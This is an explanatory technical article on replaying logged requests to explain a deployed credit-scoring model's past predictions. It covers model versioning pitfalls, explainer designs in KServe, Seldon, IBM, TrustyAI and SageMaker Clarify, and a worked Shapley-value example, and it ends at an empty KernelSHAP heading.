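# Explaining a deployed model's past predictions by replaying logged requests

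## What it means to explain one past prediction

A machine-learning model turns a set of input values into a prediction, such as the probability that a borrower will fail to repay a loan. Organisations that use such models on live cases often store each prediction with its inputs, which lets someone investigate weeks or years later how the model produced a particular prediction. The usual tool is a separate program that runs altered versions of the stored inputs through the model and compares the results to find which inputs mattered or what change would have led to a different prediction.

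Consider a lender that scores loan applications with a model. In March an applicant fills in a form, the lender's software passes the details to the model, which returns a high probability of default, and the lender refuses the loan. In September the applicant asks why.

The lender's model is deployed, meaning that it has finished training and now processes live requests. Other programs reach it through an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests. Each input value it uses, such as income or existing debt, is called a feature. The lender's software records every request and its output in a request log under an identifier, so in September an employee can find the March application with its features and score. The entry contains no reasons because the model produced only a score, which the software then compared with a cut-off.

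To learn why the model gave that number, the lender needs an explainer, a program that explains one prediction, usually by querying the model many times. Replaying a request means sending it from the log through an explainer after the original prediction. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020), written by engineers then at the London software company Seldon, includes "explanations of historic predictions" among the tasks of monitoring a deployed model, along with measuring its performance and detecting shifts in the incoming data. The paper favours black-box methods for these explanations. A black-box method needs only the model's endpoint, while a white-box method also reads the model's internals, such as the gradients that show how fast the output changes with each input.

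The result is a post-hoc explanation, an account that a separate program works out for a model that produces no explanation of its own. Sheh (2026), in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk to US insurance regulators, compared the procedure to poking a box and coming up with a theory of what is inside. Such a theory may fit all of the model's observed behavior and still misdescribe how the model produced it. Sheh warns that an outside observer usually cannot tell whether the theory is right.

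Some of what the applicant wants to know is in neither the log nor the model. The lender may have tightened its cut-off that week, or a loan officer may have made the final decision. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020) separates the prediction from the decision it helps someone make, and points out that people typically care about the decision. An explainer attached to the model explains only the score. An employee could also answer the applicant's letter by citing the lending policy, without using the model. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) would call that a justification, because it gives grounds for thinking the decision was a good one and need not describe how the lender reached it.

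### One prediction and the whole model

The applicant's question is about one prediction. A regulator or the lender's own risk department more often asks about the whole model: which features it relies on across all applicants, how accurate it is, and whether it treats different groups alike. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation* (2018) uses "how" for explanations of the whole algorithm and "why" for explanations of the prediction for a particular input.

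A summary of what a model relies on overall can't replace an explanation of a single prediction. If few applicants have ever been bankrupt, a past bankruptcy will barely affect the summary, but it may decide the prediction for an applicant who has one. Nor can an explanation of a single prediction replace the summary, because, as Sheh told the regulators, it may not hold for a slightly different case.

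The two kinds of account also require work from different people. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that developers and the deciding institution have to show that a model is reliable enough to use, based on its overall track record. A person who disputes an individual decision has to find the error in that decision, usually without any expertise. Good overall results do not settle the complaint, because a model can perform equally well across demographic groups and still have refused this applicant for a bad reason.

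### Four questions in one "why"

Researchers noticed early that people who ask an AI system for an explanation want different things. *Questioning the AI* (2020) matched explanation methods to types of user question, such as "why", "why not" and "what if". In the applicant's letter, "why" could mean any of the following:

- Which inputs moved the score towards refusal, and by how much?
- What change in the inputs would have turned the refusal into an approval?
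- Was the prediction correct?
- What makes people repay their loans or default on them?

The lender can replay the logged request to find out which inputs moved the score and what change would have altered it. However many times it queries the model, it will not learn whether the prediction was correct or what causes default, because those are facts about borrowers rather than about the model's behaviour.

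A feature attribution is the usual way to show which inputs moved the score. It divides the prediction among the features, giving each one a number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that every such division is relative to a reference. High debt "added" to the applicant's score only relative to a reference such as the average applicant or a sample of past ones, and a different reference can give different numbers for the same prediction.

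A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different prediction. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had had less existing debt. Picking the feature with the largest attribution does not reliably identify such a change. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) explains that changing the most important features may be neither sufficient nor necessary to alter the outcome. An old default might account for most of the applicant's score, while a modest reduction in debt would have been enough to get the loan approved, even though debt contributed little to the score.

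There is also rarely just one counterfactual. Less debt might have changed the decision, or a higher income, or some of each. Which counterfactual is useful depends on what the applicant means to do next. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims at a better decision in future, from contestability, which aims at getting a past decision revoked. For recourse, the applicant needs to know about things a person can change. To contest the refusal, it would be more useful to learn that the score depended on something the lender should not have used, such as race or sex, which the applicant cannot change at will. An explainer that returns only the smallest or most practical change may well omit the counterfactual that would have supported a complaint.

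It is hard to establish whether the prediction was correct, because the lender refused the loan and nobody will ever observe whether this applicant would have repaid it. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this general difficulty, known as the selective labels problem, in which lending outcomes exist only for people who passed an earlier selection. The same outcomes are missing from the training data, since lenders train their models on applications they granted, as Kozodoi, Katsas and Lessmann note in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). Techniques called reject inference estimate the missing outcomes, but they rely on an assumption about how refused applicants resemble accepted ones. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested that assumption on consumer credit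 in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. Even a known outcome would be limited evidence, because a borrower with a one-in-five chance of default will usually repay, and the repayment does not prove the estimate wrong.

A prediction can also be wrong because the input was wrong. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank turns down for a high debt-to-income ratio that comes from a clerical error or an out-of-date record. The model processed the ratio it received correctly, and an explainer will show that the ratio mattered. Aisha can spot the mistake only if the explanation mentions the ratio and a threshold she knows she meets. A counterfactual about some other feature could be just as true but would not reveal the error. They argue that the better safeguard is to show applicants the data on file and let them correct it. A replay can sometimes give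 good reason to suspect an input error, but confirming it requires information from outside the model.

The question about causes is probably the easiest to mistake for one that an explainer can settle, because "debt raised your score" sounds like "debt makes people default". The documentation of SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, warns against this mistake in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues. They simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so that they knew the true effect of every feature, then trained a model on the data and applied SHAP. It showed that reporting more bugs raised the model's predicted chance of renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one made renewal less likely, but heavy users who needed the product encountered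 more bugs, reported more of them, and renewed anyway. SHAP had described the model correctly, but adding bugs to the product would have reduced renewals.

*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's causal effect by comparing the average outcome if someone were to set the feature to one standard deviation above its mean with the average outcome if they were to set it to one standard deviation below. In small artificial datasets with a known causal structure, SHAP differed from this measure in both directions. It gave a high attribution to a feature that was a consequence of the outcome, although changing that feature would not have affected the outcome. It gave a low attribution to a cause that worked entirely through another feature, because the model could get the same information from the feature in between.

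A refused loan applicant may be able to improve the model's prediction without improving their ability to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) calls a better prediction "acceptance" and a better ability to repay "improvement", and argues that advice to applicants should bring about both. A counterfactual obtained by querying the model doesn't guarantee improvement, and it doesn't guarantee acceptance either if the lender has since changed the model.

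### Explaining in March and explaining in September

The lender could have computed an explanation in March, along with the score, and stored both. The explainer would then have queried the same model that produced the score. This takes a lot of computation, because a black-box explanation needs many queries and the lender would have to run them for every application, including those nobody ever asks about. The lender would also have had to guess what people would later ask. A stored list of the most influential features doesn't much help someone who wants to know in September whether a corrected debt figure would have made a difference. Klaise and colleagues therefore described computing explanations on demand, using a copy of the model if necessary to keep the explainer's queries separate from live traffic.

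If the lender waits, it can no longer be certain which model it is explaining. The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) retrained their models at intervals from an hour to a few months, and none reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. Even if the lender retrained only every few months, the March model would probably be out of service by September.

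The replacement can be hard to notice. *Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Meta that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. An automatic process retrains the model every night and redirects a fixed pointer to the new version, so programs that depend on the model start using that version without any change to their own code. Meta keeps old versions for a limited time, after which no one can reproduce their results. A lender with a similar arrangement could replay the March request in September, receive a plausible explanation and no error message, and never realise that it had explained a different model.

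Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, measured how such a switch can change decisions. The paper's motivating case is much like the applicant's, with a bank refusing a loan today and an examiner demanding the reasons six months later. Han fitted two versions of a simple credit model to a public set of home-equity credit data. Both used the same five features and cut-offs, but the second version had more training data. On 1,937 applications that neither version had trained on, their overall accuracy was nearly identical, yet 23 applications received a different action. In one of them, the old version estimated the risk at 0.558 and denied the application. The new version estimated it at 0.549, just under the cut-off of 0.55, and referred the case for review. An explanation from the new version would therefore explain a referral instead of the denial that was issued.

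Twenty-three cases is about one in eighty, and all of them started close to a cut-off. Replaying a request on the successor model can still give the wrong explanation in the other cases, because two models can lead to the same action for different reasons. *ReasonX* (2026) trained two small decision trees on two halves of a dataset about income and put the same person through both. The trees made the same prediction but used slightly different thresholds, and some of the statements about what would have changed the first tree's result no longer held in full for the second. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (2021), on systems at the European Central Bank, warns of contradictory explanations for the same case after retraining, because an explanation of one prediction depends on how the model behaves in a small neighbourhood of the input, and retraining can change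 that behaviour. Han's experiment and the pair of trees are also mild tests, because the features were the same before and after. If the successor uses a feature that the lender did not collect in March, the logged request is not a complete input for it.

Han solved this by keeping the old version of the model. When rerun on the disputed application, it returned the same score and the same denial. Han then checked the stated reasons by changing one feature at a time, and each of the three changes brought the score below the cut-off, as the reasons implied. The refused applicant's lender can do the same in September if its log records which model version produced each score and it still has that version.

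## System documents: how an explainer is attached and a logged request replayed

Whether the lender can explain the March score with the March model depends partly on what its software logs and how the explainer finds the model. The companies and projects that make such software describe it in papers and manuals. These are good evidence of how the parts connect, and a few report running times, but they seldom include tests of whether the explanations are right.

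### From the live request to the explanation

In the design that Klaise and colleagues proposed, the lender runs the model and the explainer as two separate programs. The model has a predict endpoint. The explainer has its own explain endpoint and holds the address of the model's predict endpoint. The refused applicant's request would travel as follows:

1. In March the lender's website sends the applicant's features to the predict endpoint, and the model returns a score.
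2. A logging program copies the request and the response and passes them to a broker, which distributes messages to other programs.
3. One of those programs writes the copies to storage. Others can check whether the request looks unusual or whether applications in general have changed.
4. In September an employee finds the stored request and sends the same features to the explain endpoint.
5. The explainer makes altered versions of the features, sends each to the predict endpoint and collects the scores.
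6. The explainer computes an explanation from the altered features and their scores, and returns it to the employee.

The website waits only for the first step. Logging and monitoring don't slow the predictions because they run in separate programs, which start when there are messages to process and shut down when there are none.

Logging can fail without anyone noticing, because the model still returns scores. Open Data Hub is an open-source platform for running models. Its manual, *Overview of monitoring your AI systems*, has a note for administrators who send predictions through a model but find no data in the monitoring service. In one type of installation, they must first set up a security certificate for the logger. A lender that skipped this step might learn in September that it has no logged requests to replay.

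Because the explainer needs only the model's address, the same program can explain a decision tree or a neural network. If many people request explanations at once, the platform can start more copies of the model to handle the queries. An operator can also reserve a copy for the explainer.

### KServe and Seldon Core

Klaise and colleagues built their design on two open-source systems for running models, Seldon Core and KFServing (now called KServe). Both work on Kubernetes, software that runs and restarts programs across a group of machines.

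To log a model's requests in KServe, an operator adds an entry to the model's configuration with the address that should receive copies of them. KServe's *Basic Inference Logger* demonstrates this with a model that classifies flowers. KServe sends the input and the prediction in separate messages with the same identifier, so readers of the log can match them. The messages also contain the time and the name of the service. They have no field for the model's version, and the service could keep the same name after its owner retrained the model.

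The example also complicates replay by sending measurements of two flowers in a single request, so one identifier covers two predictions. A lender that scored applications in batches would need the applicant's position in the batch as well as the identifier.

To add an explainer to a KServe model, the user adds a second program to the model's configuration and gives it the model's network name. In KServe's *Anchors Tabular Explanation for Income Prediction*, the model uses twelve features from US census data to predict whether a person's income is high or low. The user sends the same data to an address ending in "predict" for the prediction and to one ending in "explain" for the explanation.

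The explanation in this example is an anchor, a rule under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction whatever the other features are. For a 39-year-old whom the model placed in the low-income group, the explainer returned the rule "never married and works for a state government". About 97% of the altered cases that satisfied the rule got the same prediction, but the rule applies to only about 1.5% of people in the data. "Never married" alone would apply to a third of them, with 91% getting the same prediction. Adding the employment condition therefore made the rule six percentage points more reliable but excluded most of the people it would otherwise have covered.

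In the same output, the explainer repeats the person's features next to the rule but labels education, marital status and several other features as age ranges, apparently because it looked up their numeric codes in the wrong list. The labels in the rule itself are correct. The error could mislead an employee, so one who wants to show the applicant what data the model received should take it from the log rather than from the explainer's copy.

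KServe mainly sends each request to the right program, as TrustyAI's *KServe explainer* describes, while other projects supply the explanation methods. An older manual, KServe's *InferenceService Explainer*, described connections to two explanation libraries, Seldon's Alibi and AI Explainability 360. In the current anchor example, the operator installs a specific version of an Alibi program. TrustyAI, an open-source project developed by engineers at the software company Red Hat, provides another explainer that offers LIME and SHAP.

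When the TrustyAI explainer runs SHAP, it compares each case with background data built from recent requests, adding synthetic ones when it has too few (KServe, *TrustyAI explainer*). The defaults are ten stored requests and ten synthetic ones (TrustyAI, 2024). If the lender replayed the March application in September, the explainer would compare the applicant with a handful of people who had applied shortly before the replay. The attributions could then differ from those the applicant would have received in March, even if the lender had kept the same model.

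Seldon Core 2 treats an explainer as another model with a few extra settings. According to Seldon's *Explainability*, one setting selects the method and another names either the model to explain or a pipeline (a chain of processing steps that may contain several models). If the lender's software converts an application into other quantities before scoring it, an explainer attached to the whole pipeline can describe the score in terms of what the applicant wrote on the form, whereas one attached to the last model can use only the converted quantities.

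In Seldon's commercial platform, a user replays a logged request by finding it in a list and clicking the "View explanation" button next to it, as *Tabular Explanations* describes. For tabular data, the platform offers anchors and Kernel SHAP, the black-box version of SHAP. *Model Explanations* also lists anchors for images. The previous generation, Seldon Core 1, supported integrated gradients as well, a white-box method, but its original explainer server accepted only explainers saved under Python 3.7, according to *Model Explainers*. A lender that archives an old model may therefore also need to archive an explainer and the software that can load it.

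The requests in the list come from Metronome, Seldon's logging program. According to Seldon's *Request Logging*, Metronome splits batches into individual entries, so two predictions don't share an identifier, and it can add readable names for coded values. By default it accepts messages of up to 300 kilobytes. That is plenty for a loan application, but Seldon warns that images and long texts may exceed it.

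A Seldon model's response includes an identifier and a version number, so a log of responses can show which version scored the applicant. But the explainer's configuration in Seldon's *Explainer examples* specifies the model only by name, "income", so a lender with an accurate record of the version could still send the replay to a newer one.

Seldon's published example of explaining a film-review classifier ends in a server error instead of an explanation. This is only one example, and the error may come from a mistake in the test request. Still, a documented method may not work, so a lender would be wise to try a replay before it needs one.

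### Looking up a request by its identifier

With KServe's explain endpoint, the employee has to find the March features and send them again. Some systems do this automatically when given an identifier.

IBM built such a system into its monitoring product, Watson OpenScale. IBM's *Explaining transactions* describes an older version, in which the scoring service attaches a transaction ID to each request and stores both in a payload table, IBM's name for the request log. The employee enters the ID or picks the transaction from a list and clicks "Explain". The system then typically creates 5,000 slightly altered versions of the request, obtains a prediction for each, and uses LIME to estimate which features mattered most.

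The employee can also change the values and rerun the analysis. For example, if an applicant says that the debt figure was wrong, the employee could enter the corrected figure and see whether the prediction changes. Another function searches for the smallest changes that would alter the prediction and the largest that would leave it the same.

"Importance" means nearly opposite things in the two analyses. In the LIME analysis, a feature is important if it strongly influenced the prediction. In the analysis of changes, IBM ranks a feature as more important if it needs a larger change, so the top feature is the one to which the model is least sensitive. A loan officer who read both screens without knowing this could give the applicant the wrong advice.

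IBM has kept this arrangement in its newer products. Its *Managing payload data* requires the payload table to have the same feature and prediction columns as the training data, with optional columns for the probability, the time and an identifier. IBM's own service for running models fills the table automatically, but customers who run their models elsewhere must send the data themselves. Users still open explanations from a list of transactions, according to *Reviewing model transactions*. However, IBM supports the software around the log for only a limited time. In *Configuring explainability in Watson OpenScale*, it told customers to upgrade before support for version 4.7 of the surrounding platform ended in July 2025.

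TrustyAI has a similar lookup, and its tutorial, *Saliency explanations on ODH*, shows a complete result. The model estimates house prices in small areas of California from eight features. The user sends the model about a thousand requests, which the TrustyAI service stores, and then asks the service for a list of their inference IDs. To get an explanation, the user sends the service one of these IDs and the number of samples SHAP should use, here 75.

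Anyone who follows the tutorial today may have problems. Its model uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and runs on a server program called MLServer. The current Open Data Hub manual says TrustyAI is supported only for models on a different one, OpenVINO Model Server, and warns that installing TrustyAI alongside other models can cause errors.

### Reading a published replay

The tutorial's result dates from July 2024 and explains a request for which the model had predicted a low price. Prices are in units of $100,000. The service returned a background value of 2.136, which is what the model predicts on average for the background data, and a score for each feature. It labels the features only by number, so the user has to match them to the list of inputs. With the names filled in, the scores are:

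| Feature | Score | "Confidence" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median income | 0.058 | 0.129 |
| Median house age | −0.026 | 0.144 |
| Average rooms per household | 0.054 | 0.153 |
| Average bedrooms per household | −0.0003 | 0.149 |
| Population | −0.011 | 0.133 |
| Average household size | −0.320 | 0.134 |
| Latitude | 0.463 | 0.132 |
| Longitude | −1.017 | 0.369 |

The scores add up to −0.799. Adding this to the background value gives about 1.34, or $134,000, which should be the model's prediction. According to the explanation, longitude lowered the price by about $102,000, latitude raised it by $46,000 and household size lowered it by $32,000. The other five features together made a difference of less than $8,000.

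The "confidence" column is harder to interpret because the manual for TrustyAI's Python library describes it only as "the confidence of this explanation as returned by the explainer". If a higher number is better, as the word "confidence" suggests, longitude has the most reliable score.

The project's own paper, *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021), points to the opposite reading. It explains that SHAP scores are estimates, because the explainer calculates them by fitting a regression to a sample of altered inputs. Existing SHAP software did not show how uncertain these estimates were, so the team planned to add error bounds, which give a range around each estimate. A wider range means less certainty.

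The published numbers behave like error bounds. Squaring the first seven, adding the squares and taking the square root gives 0.3688, exactly the value for longitude. This is the usual formula for the error in a number found by subtracting seven independently uncertain numbers from a fixed total. SHAP scores have a fixed total because they must add up to the difference between the background value and the prediction. An explainer can therefore estimate seven scores and get the last by subtraction, which gives it the combined error of the others.

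KServe's example has the same pattern. Four features each have a "confidence" of 0.0430, and the last has 0.0861, twice as much, which is what the formula gives for four equal errors. The field is therefore almost certainly an error bound, and longitude has the least certain score of the eight. In KServe's LIME results, every feature has a "confidence" of zero. LIME does make errors, so the program probably fills in a zero instead of calculating a bound.

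In the house-price example, the scores for income, house age, rooms, bedrooms and population are smaller than their error bounds, so the explanation doesn't show whether these five features raised or lowered the estimated price. An employee who read the error-bound column as a measure of confidence might tell a customer that the area's income had raised the estimate by $5,800, even though the error bound is more than twice that amount. The scores for the other three features, household size, latitude and longitude, are more than twice their bounds, so their directions are more reliable.

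Taking more samples would probably have made the bounds smaller. The tutorial used 75, while the Python library's default, according to TrustyAI's documentation, is 2,048 plus twice the number of features, or 2,064 for this model. Larger samples take longer because SHAP tests each combination of features against every row of the background data. With 100 background rows, 75 samples would require 7,500 predictions and the library's default more than 200,000. The TrustyAI service times out after ten seconds by default, so someone who wants a more precise answer may have to raise both the sample count and the time limit.

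Even a small error bound would not show that the background data were suitable. Geada and colleagues tested their bounds on a model that gave a credit card applicant a 97% probability of rejection. They replaced one feature at a time with values from 100 training cases and compared the change in the prediction with the feature's SHAP score. The result fell within the bound for three of the four features. It fell outside for income, most likely, they thought, because the 100 cases did not cover a wide enough range of incomes. They acknowledged that the comparison is rough, because a SHAP score also reflects how features act in combination, which replacing a single feature does not measure.

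### Which model the explainer reaches

In TrustyAI's tutorial, the user must supply the inference ID, the model server's address, and the model's name and version, which the user types in as "v1". The ID identifies the logged input, and the other values determine which model the explainer queries. No step in the tutorial checks that this model made the logged prediction.

If the lender had retrained its model in June and kept the same name and address, a replay in September would explain the June model. The same could happen with KServe, where the explainer has the model's network name, and with Seldon, where it has the model's name without a version.

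The employee can catch many of these mistakes by sending the logged features to the predict endpoint before requesting an explanation and comparing the result with the logged score. If the scores differ, the model or something else in the system has changed, and the explanation would be about a different prediction. A match is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since two versions of the model can give an applicant the same score for different reasons.

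Adding up the SHAP scores is a less reliable check. TrustyAI's documented function takes the input, the output and the model separately, on the assumption that the output came from that model. If a program supplied the March output with the June model, the scores might add up to the logged prediction even though the wrong model had processed the altered cases.

Keeping the old version, as Han did, helps only if the replay uses it. TrustyAI's call already accepts a version, so the lender's software could fill it in from the log instead of relying on the employee to enter it.

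### Starting a temporary copy

*Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the explanation service that Amazon's cloud division added to SageMaker, its platform for building and running models. The user provides a file of cases and a configuration that specifies the model to use. Clarify then starts a separate server with a copy of the model, sends its queries there, and saves the explanations to storage.

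The engineers chose not to query the live model because a large explanation job could overwhelm it with requests and delay real customers. The artificial cases would also mix with real ones in the lender's monitoring statistics, where they might look like a sudden change in its applicants. The engineers considered running the model inside the explanation program, which would have avoided network delays, but some models cannot run that way.

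A temporary server also makes it easier to explain an old model. The user chooses which model to start, so a lender that still had the March version could run it for the few minutes the job required, without keeping it on a server all year.

Hardt and colleagues measured how long Clarify took to compute Kernel SHAP values for the German credit dataset, which they duplicated to make larger files. On one machine, 1,000 cases took 16 minutes and cost $0.13, 10,000 took 90 minutes and cost $0.71, and 100,000 took 811 minutes and cost $6.43. With two machines each for the explainer and the model, the largest job took 197 minutes and cost less in total. Doubling the machines made the job four times as fast because the single-machine version had left some processor cores idle.

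At the rate of the largest job, an explanation took about half a second and cost less than a hundredth of a cent. These are 2021 prices for a small, fast model, and a model with more features or slower predictions would cost more to explain. Still, for an ordinary credit model, computing cost seems a weak reason for a lender not to explain every application.

Explaining a single disputed application would take much longer than half a second, because Clarify needs three to five minutes to start the model server. In the first months after Clarify's launch, half of customers' explanation jobs finished within 5 minutes and 99% within 103 minutes. This is fast enough for answering an applicant's letter but too slow for a customer waiting on the telephone.

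The British lender Zopa partly avoided this wait when it used Clarify for its fraud-detection model. Its data scientists ran jobs that sent millions of artificial cases to a temporary server, and stored the SHAP values for each real application. They then passed the features that had contributed most to a high fraud score to the underwriter reviewing the application. Zopa ran these jobs away from its customer-facing systems because the jobs required heavy computation and nobody needed the results immediately.

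SageMaker can also attach the explainer to a live endpoint. The service then explains every request by default, but the operator can write a filter to select which ones (AWS, *ClarifyExplainerConfig*). The number of samples affects how long each request takes (AWS, *ClarifyShapConfig*), so a more precise explanation can mean a slower response.

### Storing the explanation with the prediction

If the lender computes an explanation for every application in March, it doesn't need to replay anything in September. *Explainability*, published by the appliedAI Institute, a German nonprofit, presents a working example. The program that runs the model computes SHAP values for each prediction and attaches them to it, and the system logs the input, output and explanation under one request ID. The system has an explain endpoint like those in KServe, but this endpoint only looks up the stored explanation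 and draws it as a chart.

The institute chose this design so that users could get an explanation later without access to the original version of the model. It also avoids two of the problems with TrustyAI's approach, because the employee cannot choose the wrong model and the background data are those the explainer used in March. A stored explanation also remains readable if the explainer disappears, as some hosted explainers did when providers withdrew them in 2026.

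A stored explanation keeps any error it had when it was computed. If the explainer used too few samples in March, everyone who looks up the request gets the same inaccurate scores. Matching lookups are therefore no evidence that the explanation is right, whereas an employee who replays the request twice and gets different scores at least learns that something is uncertain. The lender should store the error bounds, the number of samples and the background data along with the scores, so that someone can later judge how far to trust the explanation.

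If the program computes the explanation before it returns the prediction, every applicant also has to wait for the explanation. A lender could avoid this delay by using the separate logging that Klaise and colleagues described and adding an explainer to the programs that receive copies of the requests. The explainer would then explain the March predictions shortly after the model made them, while the March model was still in service.

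The lender still needs the original model to answer questions it did not anticipate in March. It is probably safest to store a basic explanation with each prediction and keep every version of the model, so that an employee can start a temporary copy when someone asks something new.

The table compares the designs for a lender that has to explain an old prediction.

| Design | What the lender must keep | Computing cost | Wait for the person asking | What happens when the lender replaces the model |
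|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer queries the live model (KServe, Seldon, IBM, TrustyAI) | The logged features and a working explainer | Many predictions for each explanation, such as 5,000 for IBM's LIME | Up to ten seconds under TrustyAI's default limit | The explainer may query the new model without any warning |
| Explainer queries a permanent copy (Klaise and colleagues) | The logged features, a working explainer and a running copy of the model | The same number of predictions, plus a second server | Similar to querying the live model | The explanation stays correct only if the lender leaves the old copy in place |
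| Explainer starts a temporary copy (Hardt and colleagues) | The logged features and a saved file of each model version | $0.13 for 1,000 cases and $6.43 for 100,000 in 2021 | Several minutes, mostly to start the server | The lender can start the old version if it saved the file and recorded which version to use |
| System stores an explanation with each prediction (appliedAI Institute) | The explanation, and preferably its settings and background data | One explanation for every prediction, including those nobody asks about | The time it takes to look up a record | The stored explanation still describes the old model, but new questions require that model |

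## How the explanation methods compute their answers

Each of these designs needs a method for turning the model's scores into an explanation. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they combine the scores, so two methods can produce different explanations of the same prediction even when both are calculated correctly.

A model small enough to check by hand makes the differences easy to see. Suppose the lender uses this formula:

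score = 40 + 20a + 10b + 20ab

Here a is 1 if the applicant has a stable income and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the applicant has never missed a payment and 0 otherwise. A higher score is better, unlike a higher probability of default, and the lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. The last term is a bonus for applicants who meet both conditions. There are only four possible results:

| | Missed a payment (b = 0) | No missed payment (b = 1) |
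|---|---|---|
| No stable income (a = 0) | 40, refused | 50, refused |
| Stable income (a = 1) | 60, approved | 90, approved |

The refused applicant meets neither condition and scores 40.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. What a member adds can depend on who has already joined, so the rule averages each member's contribution over every order in which the group could form. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on this rule, treating features as the members and the prediction as the earnings.

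The explainer needs a starting point, so take a reference applicant who meets both conditions and scores 90. It replaces the reference applicant's values with the refused applicant's, one at a time:

- If it changes income first, the score falls from 90 to 50. Changing the payment record then lowers it to 40. Income accounts for −40 and the payment record for −10.
- If it changes the payment record first, the score falls from 90 to 60. Changing income then lowers it to 40. The payment record accounts for −30 and income for −20.

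The averages are −30 for income and −20 for the payment record. They add up to −50, the whole difference between the two applicants. The general formula for feature i, in a model with M features, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The value v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others are "absent", which here means they have the reference applicant's values. The second bracket is therefore the change in score when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

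Each feature can be present or absent, so M features have 2^M combinations. That is about a million combinations for 20 features and about 10^15 for 50. Hardt and colleagues consider the full calculation impractical even for a moderate number of features, such as 50. At a million predictions a second, running all the combinations of 50 features would take about 36 years for one applicant and one reference.

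The main argument for Shapley's rule is that no other rule meets a certain set of conditions. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) explains them in terms of salaries. The salaries must add up to the company's profit, an employee who never contributes gets nothing, and two employees who contribute equally get the same salary. Someone who works for two companies receives the sum of what each would pay. These conditions determine how to divide the total only after someone has defined v, and they don't determine what an absent feature should mean.

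They also divide the effects of a combination by convention. In the loan example, losing a stable income would alone lower the reference applicant's score by 40 points, and a missed payment would alone lower it by 30. Together they lower it by 50 rather than 70, because either one loses the same 20-point bonus. Shapley's rule divides this overlap equally between the two. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, define interaction values that show the overlap separately, which here would be −40 for income, −30 for the payment record and +20 for the two together. They also asked 34 people to divide a 60-point rise in disease risk between a fever and a cough that mattered only in combination, and the most popular answer was an equal split. An equal split is therefore a natural convention, though nothing in the model requires it.

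Without the bonus, the choice of method would matter much less. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that for a purely linear model, three common conditions leave only one possible attribution relative to a given baseline. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, unused features must get zero, and the attribution of a sum of models must be the sum of their attributions. For the score 40 + 20a + 10b, every method that meets these conditions would give −20 and −10 against the same reference applicant. Taimeskhanov and Garreau nevertheless consider the usual conditions too restrictive and note that researchers do not agree on what makes an attribution correct.

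### The reference and the decision

Now compare the refused applicant with someone who has a stable income but has missed a payment, and who scores 60. The two differ only in income, so the Shapley values are −20 for income and 0 for the payment record. The payment record was a substantial reason for the refusal in the earlier comparison but is not a reason in this one, even though the applicant, the model and the score of 40 are the same.

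Both answers are correct. Laberge and Pequignot describe such values as answers to contrastive questions, such as why the model predicts a higher risk of stroke for one person than for another. The first comparison explains why the applicant scored lower than someone with an excellent record, and the second explains why the applicant scored lower than someone the lender barely approved.

Explainers usually avoid relying on one reference person by using background data. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes the calculation as averaging the Shapley values over every row of the background data. Suppose the lender has 100 past applicants, of whom 60 meet both conditions, 20 have only a stable income, 10 have only a clean payment record and 10 have neither. The lender could use all of them or only some:

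| Reference | Its average score | Income | Payment record |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One applicant who meets both conditions | 90 | −30 | −20 |
| One applicant with only a stable income | 60 | −20 | 0 |
| All 100 past applicants | 75 | −22 | −13 |
| The 80 whom the lender approved | 82.5 | −27.5 | −15 |
| The 20 whom the lender refused | 45 | 0 | −5 |

Income has the larger attribution in the first four rows and none in the last, because none of the applicants the lender refused had a stable income. If an explainer fills its background data with recent requests, as TrustyAI's does, its attributions could shift between such rows as the mix of applicants changes. "Income: −22" therefore means little unless the lender also reports whom it compared the applicant with. Sarpong and Commey say that five choices, including this reference, define an attribution and that anyone who publishes an attribution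 should report them.

The table also doesn't show what the applicant would have to change to get the loan. A clean payment record alone would not have been enough, even though the payment record's attribution against the reference applicant who scored 90 is −20 and the applicant is 20 points below the cut-off. A clean record would have raised the score only to 50, because the bonus also requires a stable income. A stable income alone would have raised the score to 60 and secured the loan.

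Changing even the feature with the largest attribution may not be enough to reverse a refusal. If the cut-off were 65, the applicant would be 25 points short. Income has an attribution of −30, but changing income alone would raise the score only to 60, and the application would still be refused. The employee has to run the changed application through the model to find out whether a change would alter the decision.

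### KernelSHAP

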